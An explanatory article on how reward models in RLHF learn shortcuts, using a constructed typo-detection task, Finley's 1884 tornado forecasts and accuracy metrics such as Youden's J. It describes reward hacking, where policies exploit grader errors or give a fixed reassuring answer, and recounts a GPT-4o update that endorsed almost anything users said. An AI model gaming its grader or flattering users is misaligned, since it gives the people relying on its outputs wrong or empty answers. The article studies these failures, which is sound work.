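# Reward models that learn shortcuts instead of the intended task

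## What a reward model is and where it can go wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's answers. Developers train it on judgements, usually people's choices between two answers to the same question. They then use its scores to train the model that produces the answers, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model to it, and optimising the policy against the reward model.

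Reward models exist because having people judge every answer is expensive and slow. People also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A reward model learns from a limited set of these choices to score any answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list two alternatives: language models acting as judges, and programs that check an answer mechanically, such as unit tests for code. The term "grader" covers all of these.

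### The typo task

As a constructed example, suppose a publisher wants a model that reads pages of printed books and reports any typos. Of 10,000 pages, 100 contain a typo. The base rate π, which is the share of cases in which the rare event (here, a typo) occurs, is therefore 1%. The publisher also has an older detector that catches 90 of the 100 pages with typos and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 clean pages.

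The intended task is to find the typos on each page. Answering "no typos found" for every page avoids that task. A fixed favourable answer like this is a stock reassurance, and on these pages it is right 99 times in 100.

To train a model on the task, proofreaders first label each page "typo" or "clean". A model that sorts inputs into such classes is called a classifier. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the labels. Training usually lowers the loss by gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the model would reduce the loss, changes them all slightly in those directions, and repeats. This procedure contains no definition of a typo, so the model may learn any rule that lowers the loss on the labelled pages, including one that doesn't detect typos.

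When a policy is trained against a grader, nobody supplies the right answer. The policy produces an answer to a page, the grader scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually lower the score by a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models trained this way often end up producing nonsense that scores well.

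### The pairwise loss

The standard reward model learns from pairs. Let x be the prompt (here, a page with the instruction to look for typos), a the answer the labeller preferred, b the answer the labeller rejected, and r(x, a) and r(x, b) the scores the reward model gives them. The loss on that pair is

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

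Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the reward model's training loss from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. That model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a beats b at p_a/(p_a + p_b). Writing each strength as e^r allows the score r to take any value. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_a) then turns the probability into σ(r_a − r_b). Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of −log σ(r_a − r_b) over all pairs, where a is the preferred answer. This is an ordinary classifier loss, and *Lecture 2* of Lambert's accompanying course describes the reward model as learning to classify which answer the labeller preferred.

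If a page has "recieve" on line 14, answer A, which reports the misspelling, should score higher than answer B, which says "no typos found". If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Reversing the scores gives σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and a loss of about 1.31. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. Gradient descent also makes a stronger correction when the model ranks the pair wrongly, because the magnitude of the loss's slope is 1 − σ(difference), which is about 0.73 for the reversed scores and 0.27 for the correct ones.

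Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score of 12 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same page. The formula also has no term for why a was better. Answer a names a real misspelling, but it is also longer than b and quotes a line number, and any of these features can produce the difference in score.

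### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on most or all training cases but differs from it on other cases. Those other cases may be rare ones in the training data. The stock reassurance, for example, fails on the 100 typo pages in the pile. They may also be cases the training data never contained. Suppose all 100 typo pages came from one careless printer, who put a small ornament at the foot of every page, and no clean page has the ornament. The rule "ornament means typo" then fits all 10,000 labels but is useless on the next printer's books.

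The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper gives the real example of a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

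"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and works on new cases from the same source, but fails when the source changes. In the paper's toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but could only guess once the shapes moved. Shape and position both predicted the right answer in every training image, so the images couldn't show the network that it was meant to use shape.

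The ornament rule is a shortcut by that strict definition. "No typos found" doesn't fit neatly, because it fails even on fresh pages from the same source, though on so few that they barely affect the average. The looser definition, agreement on most training cases, covers both rules.

Geirhos and colleagues presented "shortcut learning" as a common name for problems that other fields had long known. Machine learning researchers called them "dataset bias" or the "Clever Hans effect". Comparative psychologists called them "unintended cue learning", as with rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues also said that a correlation in the data, such as cows standing on grass, is only an opportunity for a shortcut until the trained model's decisions depend on it.

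### When the labels are wrong

The typo finder can go wrong because its reward model has a bad rule, but people often confuse this problem with two others. The simpler of the two is bad labels, which would occur if the preferred answer in each pair were the one that matched the proofreader's verdict on the page and the proofreaders missed 40 of the 100 typos.

If the proofreaders miss typos at random, out of fatigue, the damage is limited. A reward model that cannot tell the missed pages from the caught ones will learn a 60% probability that the correct report is preferred. This is a score difference of about 0.4, so the correct report still ranks first. But if the 40 missed pages all contain doubled words like "the the", which readers easily overlook, the labels will favor "no typos found" on every page with a doubled word. A reward model that learns this preference is fitting its labels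 correctly, so more labels from the same proofreaders will only reinforce the error.

Real labels have both kinds of error. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also report agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, in three well-known projects. Liu and colleagues treat much of this disagreement as real differences in values and expertise rather than error, and a single score cannot represent those differences. When labels are plainly wrong, reward models tend to memorise the mistakes, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

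### When the labels are right and the rule is wrong

Now suppose every label is correct and each page supplies one pair of answers. On a clean page, the preferred answer is "no typos found" and the rejected one reports an invented error. On a page with a typo, the preferred answer correctly reports it. A reward model that always scores "no typos found" highest ranks 9,900 of the 10,000 pairs correctly without checking any page for typos.

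Casper and colleagues say reward models can generalise badly "even from correctly-labeled training data", because many different scoring rules fit the same choices. They class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give the cleanest demonstration in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew and used that reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They then trained a reward model on the pairs, trained a policy on the reward model, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

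| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two are the same in front of the face, but behind the head the signed distance keeps falling, so the learned reward kept rising and the robot moved the spoon there. Weak policy training cannot explain the result, because the reward model scored the bad feeding policy at 277 and the good one at 124. These tasks are small simulations and fairly unlike language models, but because they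 are artificial, bad labels can be ruled out as the cause.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to limited data, which cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more data of the same kind would not help. It divides the features of an answer into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only accompany it. A spurious feature can gain weight because winning answers have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a core feature and so helps predict the preference. Both causes depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so adding pairs from the same distribution does not remove the model's reliance on the feature. The theory covers a simplified, log-linear model trained directly on preference pairs without a separate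 reward model. The same problem appears in the ornament example, where a million more pages from the same printers would still have the ornament on every typo page and nowhere else, and so would help less than one typo page without it.

### When the policy exploits the grader

If the publisher's old detector were used as the reward model, the policy would earn a point whenever its verdict on a page matched the detector's. A perfect proofreader would lose points on the 10 typo pages the detector misses and the 198 clean pages it wrongly flags, and would finish with 9,792 points. A policy that copied the detector's mistakes would finish with 10,000. Scoring well with the grader while failing the intended task is called reward hacking.

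Training can go wrong even if the grader hasn't learned a shortcut. Any consistent error in the grader is enough, even if the grader is a hand-written program. Wang and colleagues make this point about automatic checkers in mathematics and coding, which developers often assume to be safe. Such a checker rewards a correct final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a proof.

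A small error rate can become a large problem because the policy's answers change during training. The detector's 208 mistakes do not change, but a policy under training shifts towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent when the reward model was trained. Liu and colleagues describe the problem using two quantities, the learned score and the true usefulness of an answer. A reward model's average error over its training pairs matters less than its error on the answers that policy training selects, which tend to be the ones it overrates. High accuracy on unseen pairs therefore gives little assurance that the score will stay reliable during policy training. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but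 a higher score no longer reliably means a more useful answer.

A policy can also go wrong under a perfect grader. If every typo in the training pages was in a chapter heading, a policy could earn full marks by reading only the headings. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It is the same as the ornament problem, but in the policy.

Actual failures do not always fit one category. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, the training had included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the main rewards. Whether those labels were wrong depends on the intended task. They may have accurately recorded what users liked, but many were wrong as labels for good advice, and policy training then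 amplified the difference.

### How recent papers use the term

Geirhos and colleagues treated reward hacking as related to shortcut learning, citing a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, adapt the definition of a shortcut to pairs of answers. By their definition, a reward model has learned a shortcut when its accuracy drops sharply on data where the spurious feature no longer goes with the preferred answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply the term to cues such as length, formatting and template-like phrases. They note that a longer preferred answer is harmless if the model would still rank it first at normal length, so they strip the surface features from an answer, keep its content, and see whether the score difference shrinks or changes sign.

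Ye and colleagues say reward hacking happens when a reward model relies on spurious attributes, whereas Casper and colleagues use the term for the result of optimising an imperfect reward. On the typo task, the first would be a reward model that gives its top score to "no typos found" on every page, and the second would be a policy that has learned to give that answer.

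## Why the trivial answer scores so well on rare events

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. On the 10,000 pages of the typo task, the publisher's old detector is less accurate than a model that always answers "no typos found". The counts below show why.

| | Detector flags the page | Detector passes the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page has a typo | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
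| Page is clean | 198 false alarms | 9,702 correct passes | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detector is right on 90 + 9,702 = 9,792 pages, an accuracy of 97.9%. The constant answer is right on the 9,900 clean pages, or 99%. A publisher who chose by accuracy alone would pick the constant answer, which finds no typos, over a detector that finds 90.

Recall, the share of typo pages that the detector flags, is 90%. Precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 90/288, or 31%. The detector wrongly flags just 2% of clean pages, but there are 99 clean pages for every page with a typo, so that 2% comes to 198 false flags against 90 correct ones.

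### When a detector beats the constant answer

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean pages that the detector flags. The detector is right on a share πr + (1 − π)(1 − f) of all pages, and the constant answer on a share 1 − π. Subtracting 1 − π from both leaves the condition for the detector to win:

πr > (1 − π)f.

The left side is the share of all pages that are hits, and the right side is the share that are false alarms. Correct passes and misses drop out because the constant answer gives the same answer as the detector on those pages. Each hit therefore puts the detector one page ahead of the constant answer, and each false alarm puts it one page behind. Here it gains 90 pages and loses 198, so it gets 108 fewer pages right, 9,792 instead of 9,900. The condition is equivalent to requiring precision above 50%.

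Even with perfect recall, this detector would score below the constant answer, because its 198 false alarms would outnumber its 100 hits. At its current recall of 90%, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.91% to score higher. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 2%, it would overtake the constant answer once more than about 2.2% of pages contained a typo. The same software would therefore score lower than "no typos found" on a careful publisher's books but higher on a careless publisher's.

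The trivial answer's score also depends on what counts as one case. If each page independently has a 1% chance of containing a typo, a 300-page book has at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Always answering "no typos found" is then correct for 99% of pages but only about 5% of books.

### The tornado forecasts of 1884

A real forecaster ran into this problem in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps who made experimental tornado forecasts from March to May of that year. Twice a day, Finley marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. The published results put the share of correct forecasts generally above 95%. Pooled, they look like this:

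| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. The difference, 44 forecasts, equals Finley's false alarms minus his hits.

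A month after Finley's paper appeared, a critic signing only as "G" wrote in a letter to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), who quotes the letter in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert. Gilbert published a fuller reply under his own name in September, part of which Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*. He thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, but called it a fallacy to count correct predictions of a rare event together with those of a common one without weighting them. He wrote that anyone could match Finley's percentages "without any study of the meteorological record".

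Gilbert also wrote that never forecasting a tornado would have done better in every period Finley listed. By the counts in Murphy's table, this is true of three of the four periods. The exception is the eight-hour forecasts for May, when Finley issued only 10 tornado warnings and 8 came true. His accuracy was 98.6%, against 97.5% for never warning. Ten warnings are too few to prove that Finley had improved, but they beat the constant answer because more than half of them were correct.

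Gilbert proposed replacing accuracy with a score that divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, leaving out correct forecasts of "no tornado". Finley scores 28/123, or 23%, and a forecaster who never warns scores zero. Gilbert then corrected for lucky hits. A hundred warnings scattered at random over the 2,803 cases would hit about 1.8 tornadoes, and subtracting those from both the numerator and the denominator lowers Finley's score to 21.6%.

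### Scores that give a constant answer no credit

In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure. He imagined that an infallible witness had made some of the forecasts and an ignorant one had made the rest at random, and worked out what share the infallible witness must have made to produce Finley's table. That share is the recall minus the false-alarm rate, which for Finley is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52. Beh notes that W. J. Youden proposed the same formula for medical tests in 1950, and statisticians now call it Youden's index, or J.

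Weisstein points out in *Youden's J Statistic* that J is zero whenever recall equals the false-alarm rate. The two are equal for any rule that ignores the page, because it flags the same share of typo pages as of clean ones. J is therefore zero both for always answering "No typos found", which flags no pages, and for a coin toss, which flags half of each kind.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on typo pages and the accuracy on clean pages, with both groups weighted equally regardless of size. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks models the same way J does, but on a more familiar scale.

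| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old detector | 97.9% | 94% | 0.88 |
| "No typos found" on every page | 99% | 50% | 0 |
| "Typo" on every page | 1% | 50% | 0 |

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose language models as judges. In one example, two judges assess 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B has the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). A judge that never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either judge's.

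Collot and colleagues argue for J because developers often use a judge to find out which of two models misbehaves more, and J is the fraction of the true difference that shows up in the judge's reports. Suppose one printer has typos on 1% of pages and another on 3%. The old detector would flag 2.88% of the first printer's pages and 4.64% of the second's. Both figures are too high, but the difference between them, 1.76 points, is 0.88 times the true difference of 2 points. The constant answer reports zero typos for both printers. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

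A detector with a high J may still not be worth using. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that anyone who sets a threshold by J implicitly weights the two kinds of error in a ratio that depends on the base rate. In the typo task, one more hit raises recall by 1/100 and one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/9,900, so J weights a missed typo 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. Smits doubts that such ratios reflect what decision-makers want. A second detector that found all 100 typos but flagged 10% of clean pages would have a J of 0.90 and rank above the first, but the publisher's staff would have to check 792 more clean pages to find 10 more typos.

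### Silence from a model that can detect typos

A model that answers "no typos found" on every page may be unable to detect typos, or it may be able to detect them but give that answer because it is the most accurate one available.

The climatologist Wladimir Köppen assessed Finley's tornado forecasts by comparing the weather that followed each kind of forecast, instead of computing one overall score. According to Murphy, a tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings and 0.9% of his other forecasts. The warnings were informative, since a tornado was about thirty times as likely after one. But even after a warning, a tornado was less likely than not, so a forecaster with the same information as Finley would maximise accuracy by never issuing a warning.

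The same is true of the detector. A page it flags has a 31% chance of containing a typo, and a page it passes has a 0.1% chance. If a model knows only whether the detector flagged each page, its most accurate verdict is "no typos found" for every page, because the chance of a typo never reaches 50%.

The 50% threshold comes from treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging a page whose probability of a typo is p pays off when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

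p > F/(F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%, and all 288 flagged pages are above it. Murphy credits a writer named Nichols with making the same argument in words in 1890. Nichols argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary forecast, because the stakes are so much higher with a tornado.

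A tester can tell the incapable model from the silent one by looking at their probabilities instead of their verdicts. A model that has learned the base rate but cannot detect typos will give every page a 1% probability of a typo. As the tester lowers the threshold, this model will go straight from flagging no pages to flagging all of them. A model with the detector's information will give 288 pages a probability of 31% and the rest 0.1%. At a threshold of 25%, it will flag those 288 pages and catch 90 typos.

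### What log loss measures that accuracy does not

Accuracy changes only when a verdict changes. Classifiers usually train on log loss, which responds to every change in probability. Log loss is the average, over all pages, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

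A learner that ignores the page minimizes its log loss by predicting the base rate, 1%, for every page. The table compares this optimal constant solution with a more confident constant answer and with a model that has the detector's information.

| Probability of a typo | Accuracy at a 50% threshold | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every page | 99% | 0.070 |
| 1% on every page | 99% | 0.056 |
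| 31% on the 288 flagged pages, 0.1% on the rest | 99% | 0.026 |

All three models answer "no typos found" on every page, so they have the same accuracy. The third model's log loss is less than half the second's. Log loss also penalises the first model for overconfidence, and a model that gave typos a probability of zero would have an infinite loss after one page with a typo. Training on log loss can therefore improve a model's ability to detect typos while its answers stay the same.

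Most of the available improvement in log loss comes from giving the same answer on every page. A model that starts at 50% on every page has a log loss of 0.693. Learning the base rate lowers this to 0.056, and adding the detector's information lowers it by only another 0.030. This difference matters for which of the two rules training finds first.

The pairwise loss used for reward models is a kind of log loss, so it also reflects small changes in how strongly the model favours one answer. A grader that gives a policy one point for a correct verdict provides a coarser signal. On a page that the detector would flag, reporting a typo earns 0.31 points on average and answering "no typos found" earns 0.69. A policy with no better information than the detector's will therefore score highest by answering "no typos found".

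### When labellers miss most of the typos

These calculations assume correct labels. If the labellers notice only 30 of the 100 typos, they will mark the other 70 pages as clean. A perfect detector flags all 100 pages and matches the labels on 9,930 of the 10,000, or 99.3%. The constant answer differs from the labels only on the 30 pages where the labellers noticed a typo, so it matches on 99.7% and scores higher than the perfect detector.

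If a share π of pages contain a typo and labellers notice a share s of those typos, a perfect detector disagrees with the labellers on a share π(1 − s) of pages. Always answering "no typo" disagrees with them on a share πs. The constant answer therefore scores better whenever s is below one half, however common typos are.

The other measures suffer to different degrees:

- **Precision** drops to an apparent 30%, because the labels turn 70 correct flags into false alarms.
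- **Youden's J** barely moves. The perfect detector still flags every page labelled "typo" and only 0.7% of those labelled "clean", so its J is 0.99, against 0 for the constant answer.
- **Log loss** still favours detection. The best constant probability is now 0.3%, with a loss of 0.020. A model that recognises every typo page and gives it a 30% probability of the label "typo" has a loss of 0.006.

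A classifier trained on these labels can therefore still learn to recognise typos, but with a 50% threshold it won't report them. A reward model trained on pairs will rank the answers wrongly. If labellers prefer the correct report on only 30% of typo pages and the reward model cannot distinguish those pages from the rest, it learns to score the correct report about 0.85 lower than "no typos found". With labellers who noticed 60% of the typos, the correct report scored 0.4 higher.

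This assumes that labellers miss typos at random. If they always miss the same kind, such as doubled words, J will be misleading too, because a model that ignores doubled words will match the labels perfectly.

The 30% figure is invented, but low rates are plausible for published books. An author, an editor and a proofreader have usually read the text already, and the typos left are the ones they all missed. A labeller who reads the same way will probably miss many of them too. Labels on an unedited manuscript should be much better, because the easy typos are still there.

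Finley's data had the same weakness. Murphy records that Finley thought reports from about 800 stations were too sparse to cover the districts, and that a later critic, Hazen, objected that some tornadoes might have gone unreported. If unreported tornadoes had followed 23 of the 72 apparent false alarms, Finley would have had 51 hits and 49 false alarms, and would have scored higher than a forecaster who never warned.

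### How many errors published text contains

Books have always gone to print with errors. Warner (2019), in *How to Publish a Perfect Book*, recalls that publishers used to include errata sheets routinely and without embarrassment. Errors are hard to count because the number found depends on who is looking. In *How Many Typos?*, Downey describes reading a colleague's newly published book after she mentioned finding a typo in it. Downey also found one typo, but a different one. The less two careful readers' finds overlap, the more errors probably remain, and Downey uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how many.

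Language models disagree in a similar way. The logician Peter Smith had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT check a category theory textbook, chapter by chapter, before its third edition went to print. *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* (2026), on the blog Logic Matters, describes a second check a few months later. Claude and Gemini each found more errors in the same files, but well under half were found by both. After both had gone through the whole book, ChatGPT found still more, and supplied over a quarter of the final list of mistakes that could puzzle or mislead a reader. The models also found about three times as many trivial slips as mistakes of that kind. Smith had introduced some of the errors while making other changes, so the models hadn't overlooked all of them the first time. *Final (?) version of my LLM proofreading macro* (2025) reports the same pattern on short blog posts,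 where either ChatGPT or Claude almost always finds something the other missed.

Smith came to attribute the misses largely to chance, since a model's output varies from run to run. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that differences between models mattered more. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 systems or configurations. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but all the systems together caught 93. For each of the other seven, Litvak had deleted information, and a careful reader should have noticed that it was gone. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, but Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct, so the results don't establish precision.

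Planted errors can also be too easy. The errors in Litvak's first set were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and the benchmark became informative only after several revisions. The same problem may affect a June 2026 benchmark from the software vendor Revise, in which the best model correctly fixed 95% of planted writing errors. Errors that several human readers have missed are likely to be harder.

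In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and told it to ignore grammar and ordinary typos. Across 2,500 papers, it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 99.2% of the papers had at least one flagged mistake. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Multiplying 4.66 by 0.832 and dividing by 0.60 gives a rough estimate of 6.5 real mistakes per paper, since the inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

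Checking the flags by hand avoids part of the missed-label problem, because a mistake that the original reviewers overlooked can still count as a hit. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT to "find at least one error" in Wikipedia's featured article each day for 31 days. Bayer checked the answers by hand and judged that ChatGPT had found a valid error in 28 of the articles. Most were factual errors, but one was a typo, "Bustington" for Burlington, that a vandal had just inserted. The prompt didn't allow "no errors found" as an answer, and ChatGPT also reported errors that didn't exist, including a missing hyphen that was actually there.

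*"Dialogue" vs "Dialog" in NLP and AI research* (2025) gives a preliminary estimate that about 10% of computer-science papers on dialogue have a likely misspelling in the title or abstract, based on a search using a small GPT-4 model and some filtering rules.

These rates are much higher than the 1% in the typo task, but they are per paper, article or abstract, and most count factual or mathematical mistakes, so they are not evidence for or against a figure of one book page in a hundred. The choice of unit matters a lot, since "no mistakes found" would be wrong about nearly every paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked.

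## Why the constant answer is learned first

A model that gives every page a 1% probability of containing a typo achieves most of the possible improvement in log loss on the typo task. This doesn't by itself explain why training finds that answer first, because gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the model's current settings, without comparing possible end results. It changes the settings with the steepest slopes fastest. For a model with only two adjustable settings, these slopes are easy to work out by hand.

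### A model with two adjustable numbers

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers that trains on log loss. Let c be 1 on the pages that the publisher's old detector flags and 0 on the rest. The model's probability that a page contains a typo is

p = σ(b + wc),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The number b, known as the bias, affects every page equally. The weight w affects only the flagged pages. Both start at zero, so the model begins with a probability of 50% for every page.

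Let y be 1 for a page with the label "typo" and 0 for a page with the label "clean". The slope of the log loss is the average of p − y for the bias, and the average of (p − y)c for the weight. At the start these come to

- **bias:** 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49
- **weight:** (288 × 0.5 − 90)/10,000 = 0.0054

The sum for the weight includes only the 288 flagged pages, of which 90 contain typos.

Gradient descent moves each number against its slope, so both numbers fall. This is correct for the bias but wrong for the weight, which should be positive because flagged pages are more likely than others to contain a typo. The weight falls because the detector has low precision. Only 31% of flagged pages contain a typo, so a probability of 50% is too high even for them, and lowering the weight helps to correct it. The weight starts to rise only when the model's probability for flagged pages drops below 31%.

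Suppose the bias falls to −4.6 while the weight stays at zero. The model then gives every page a probability of 1%, and the slope for the weight is (288 × 0.01 − 90)/10,000 = −0.0087. This slope now moves the weight in the right direction, but it is about 56 times smaller than the bias's first slope. The log loss has fallen 92%, from 0.693 to 0.056, without the model using any information about any page.

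The bias is learned first because typos are rare, and a better detector would not change that order. If the cue fired on all 100 typo pages and no others, the first slope for the weight would be −0.005, which is in the right direction but 98 times smaller than the slope for the bias. If half the pages contained typos and the old detector kept its recall and false-alarm rate, the first slope would be zero for the bias and −0.22 for the weight, so the model would start learning from the cue immediately.

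In real training both numbers change at once. The table shows what happens on the original 10,000 pages if each step subtracts exactly the slope from each number.

| Steps | Probability of a typo on flagged pages | Probability of a typo on other pages | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.127 |
| 70 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.055 |
| 270 | 7% | 1.0% | 0.039 |
| 470 | 15% | 0.7% | 0.032 |
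| Eventually | 31% | 0.1% | 0.026 |

The weight moves in the wrong direction for only two steps, which does little harm here. The delay has a larger effect. After 70 steps, the model has achieved about 96% of the possible reduction in log loss, but it barely distinguishes flagged pages from the others. The probability for flagged pages first drops far below the correct 31%, then takes hundreds of steps to climb back.

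None of this later learning shows up in the accuracy, which reaches 99% after a single step and stays there.

### The optimal constant solution in larger networks

The typo model is tiny, and the detector supplies its only cue. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied whether larger networks, which must find their own cues, also begin with a constant answer. The optimal constant solution is the best answer that ignores the input. Under squared error, it is the average label. With labels of 0 and 1, that average is the base rate, which is also the optimal constant under log loss.

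Their theory covers deep linear networks, which stack several layers that only multiply and add. Such a network can represent only linear functions of its input, but it learns in a complicated enough way to resemble ordinary networks, and mathematicians can solve its training exactly. A technique called singular value decomposition breaks the correlations between inputs and labels into separate patterns. Each one pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the labels, and has a singular value, s, that measures its strength. If training starts from small weights, the network's grasp of a pattern at time t is

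a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) e^(−2st/τ)),

where a₀ is its starting value, d measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the data, and τ depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off at s/d.

A larger singular value makes the rise come sooner. With d = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a pattern with s = 1 is half learned at about 3.5τ, and one with s = 0.5 at about 6.2τ. In a single-layer linear network, d sets the speed instead. The typo model also has one layer and behaves much like such a network. Its bias acts as an input that equals 1 on every page, while the cue equals 1 on fewer than 3% of pages.

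Rubruck and colleagues' central theorem gives conditions under which the constant pattern has the largest singular value, so the network learns it fastest. The conditions apply to two tables, one listing how similar each pair of training inputs is and the other doing the same for their labels. All entries must be positive, and within each table, every example must have the same total similarity to the whole set. The strongest pattern then links the average input to the average label. Adding a bias makes all the inputs more alike, which strengthens this pattern even if the bias starts at zero.

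The typo task does not meet these conditions, because a clean page shares its label with 9,899 other pages and a page with a typo shares its label with only 99. Rubruck and colleagues solved one case with unequal classes, in which one example appeared twice as often as the other, and early outputs leaned heavily towards the common one. To make the mathematics work, they had to give the rare example two labels of its own, which they admit looks artificial. For realistic imbalanced data, the support therefore comes from experiments.

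Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on handwritten digits. Each digit had several labels arranged in a hierarchy, with some labels shared between digits. Early in training, the networks changed their outputs without distinguishing between images, which the researchers call indifference. The rate of wrongly assigned labels also approached that of the optimal constant solution. The networks' outputs moved almost all the way to that solution, then away from it as the networks learned the task.

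The networks also moved towards the optimal constant solution when they had to tell two digits apart and one digit appeared twice as often as the other. The same happened on celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to predict, some naturally much more common than others. Both results held with squared error and with log loss. The digit task's ratio of two to one is far milder than the typo task's 99 to one, but the typo model's slopes suggest that a stronger imbalance would increase the effect.

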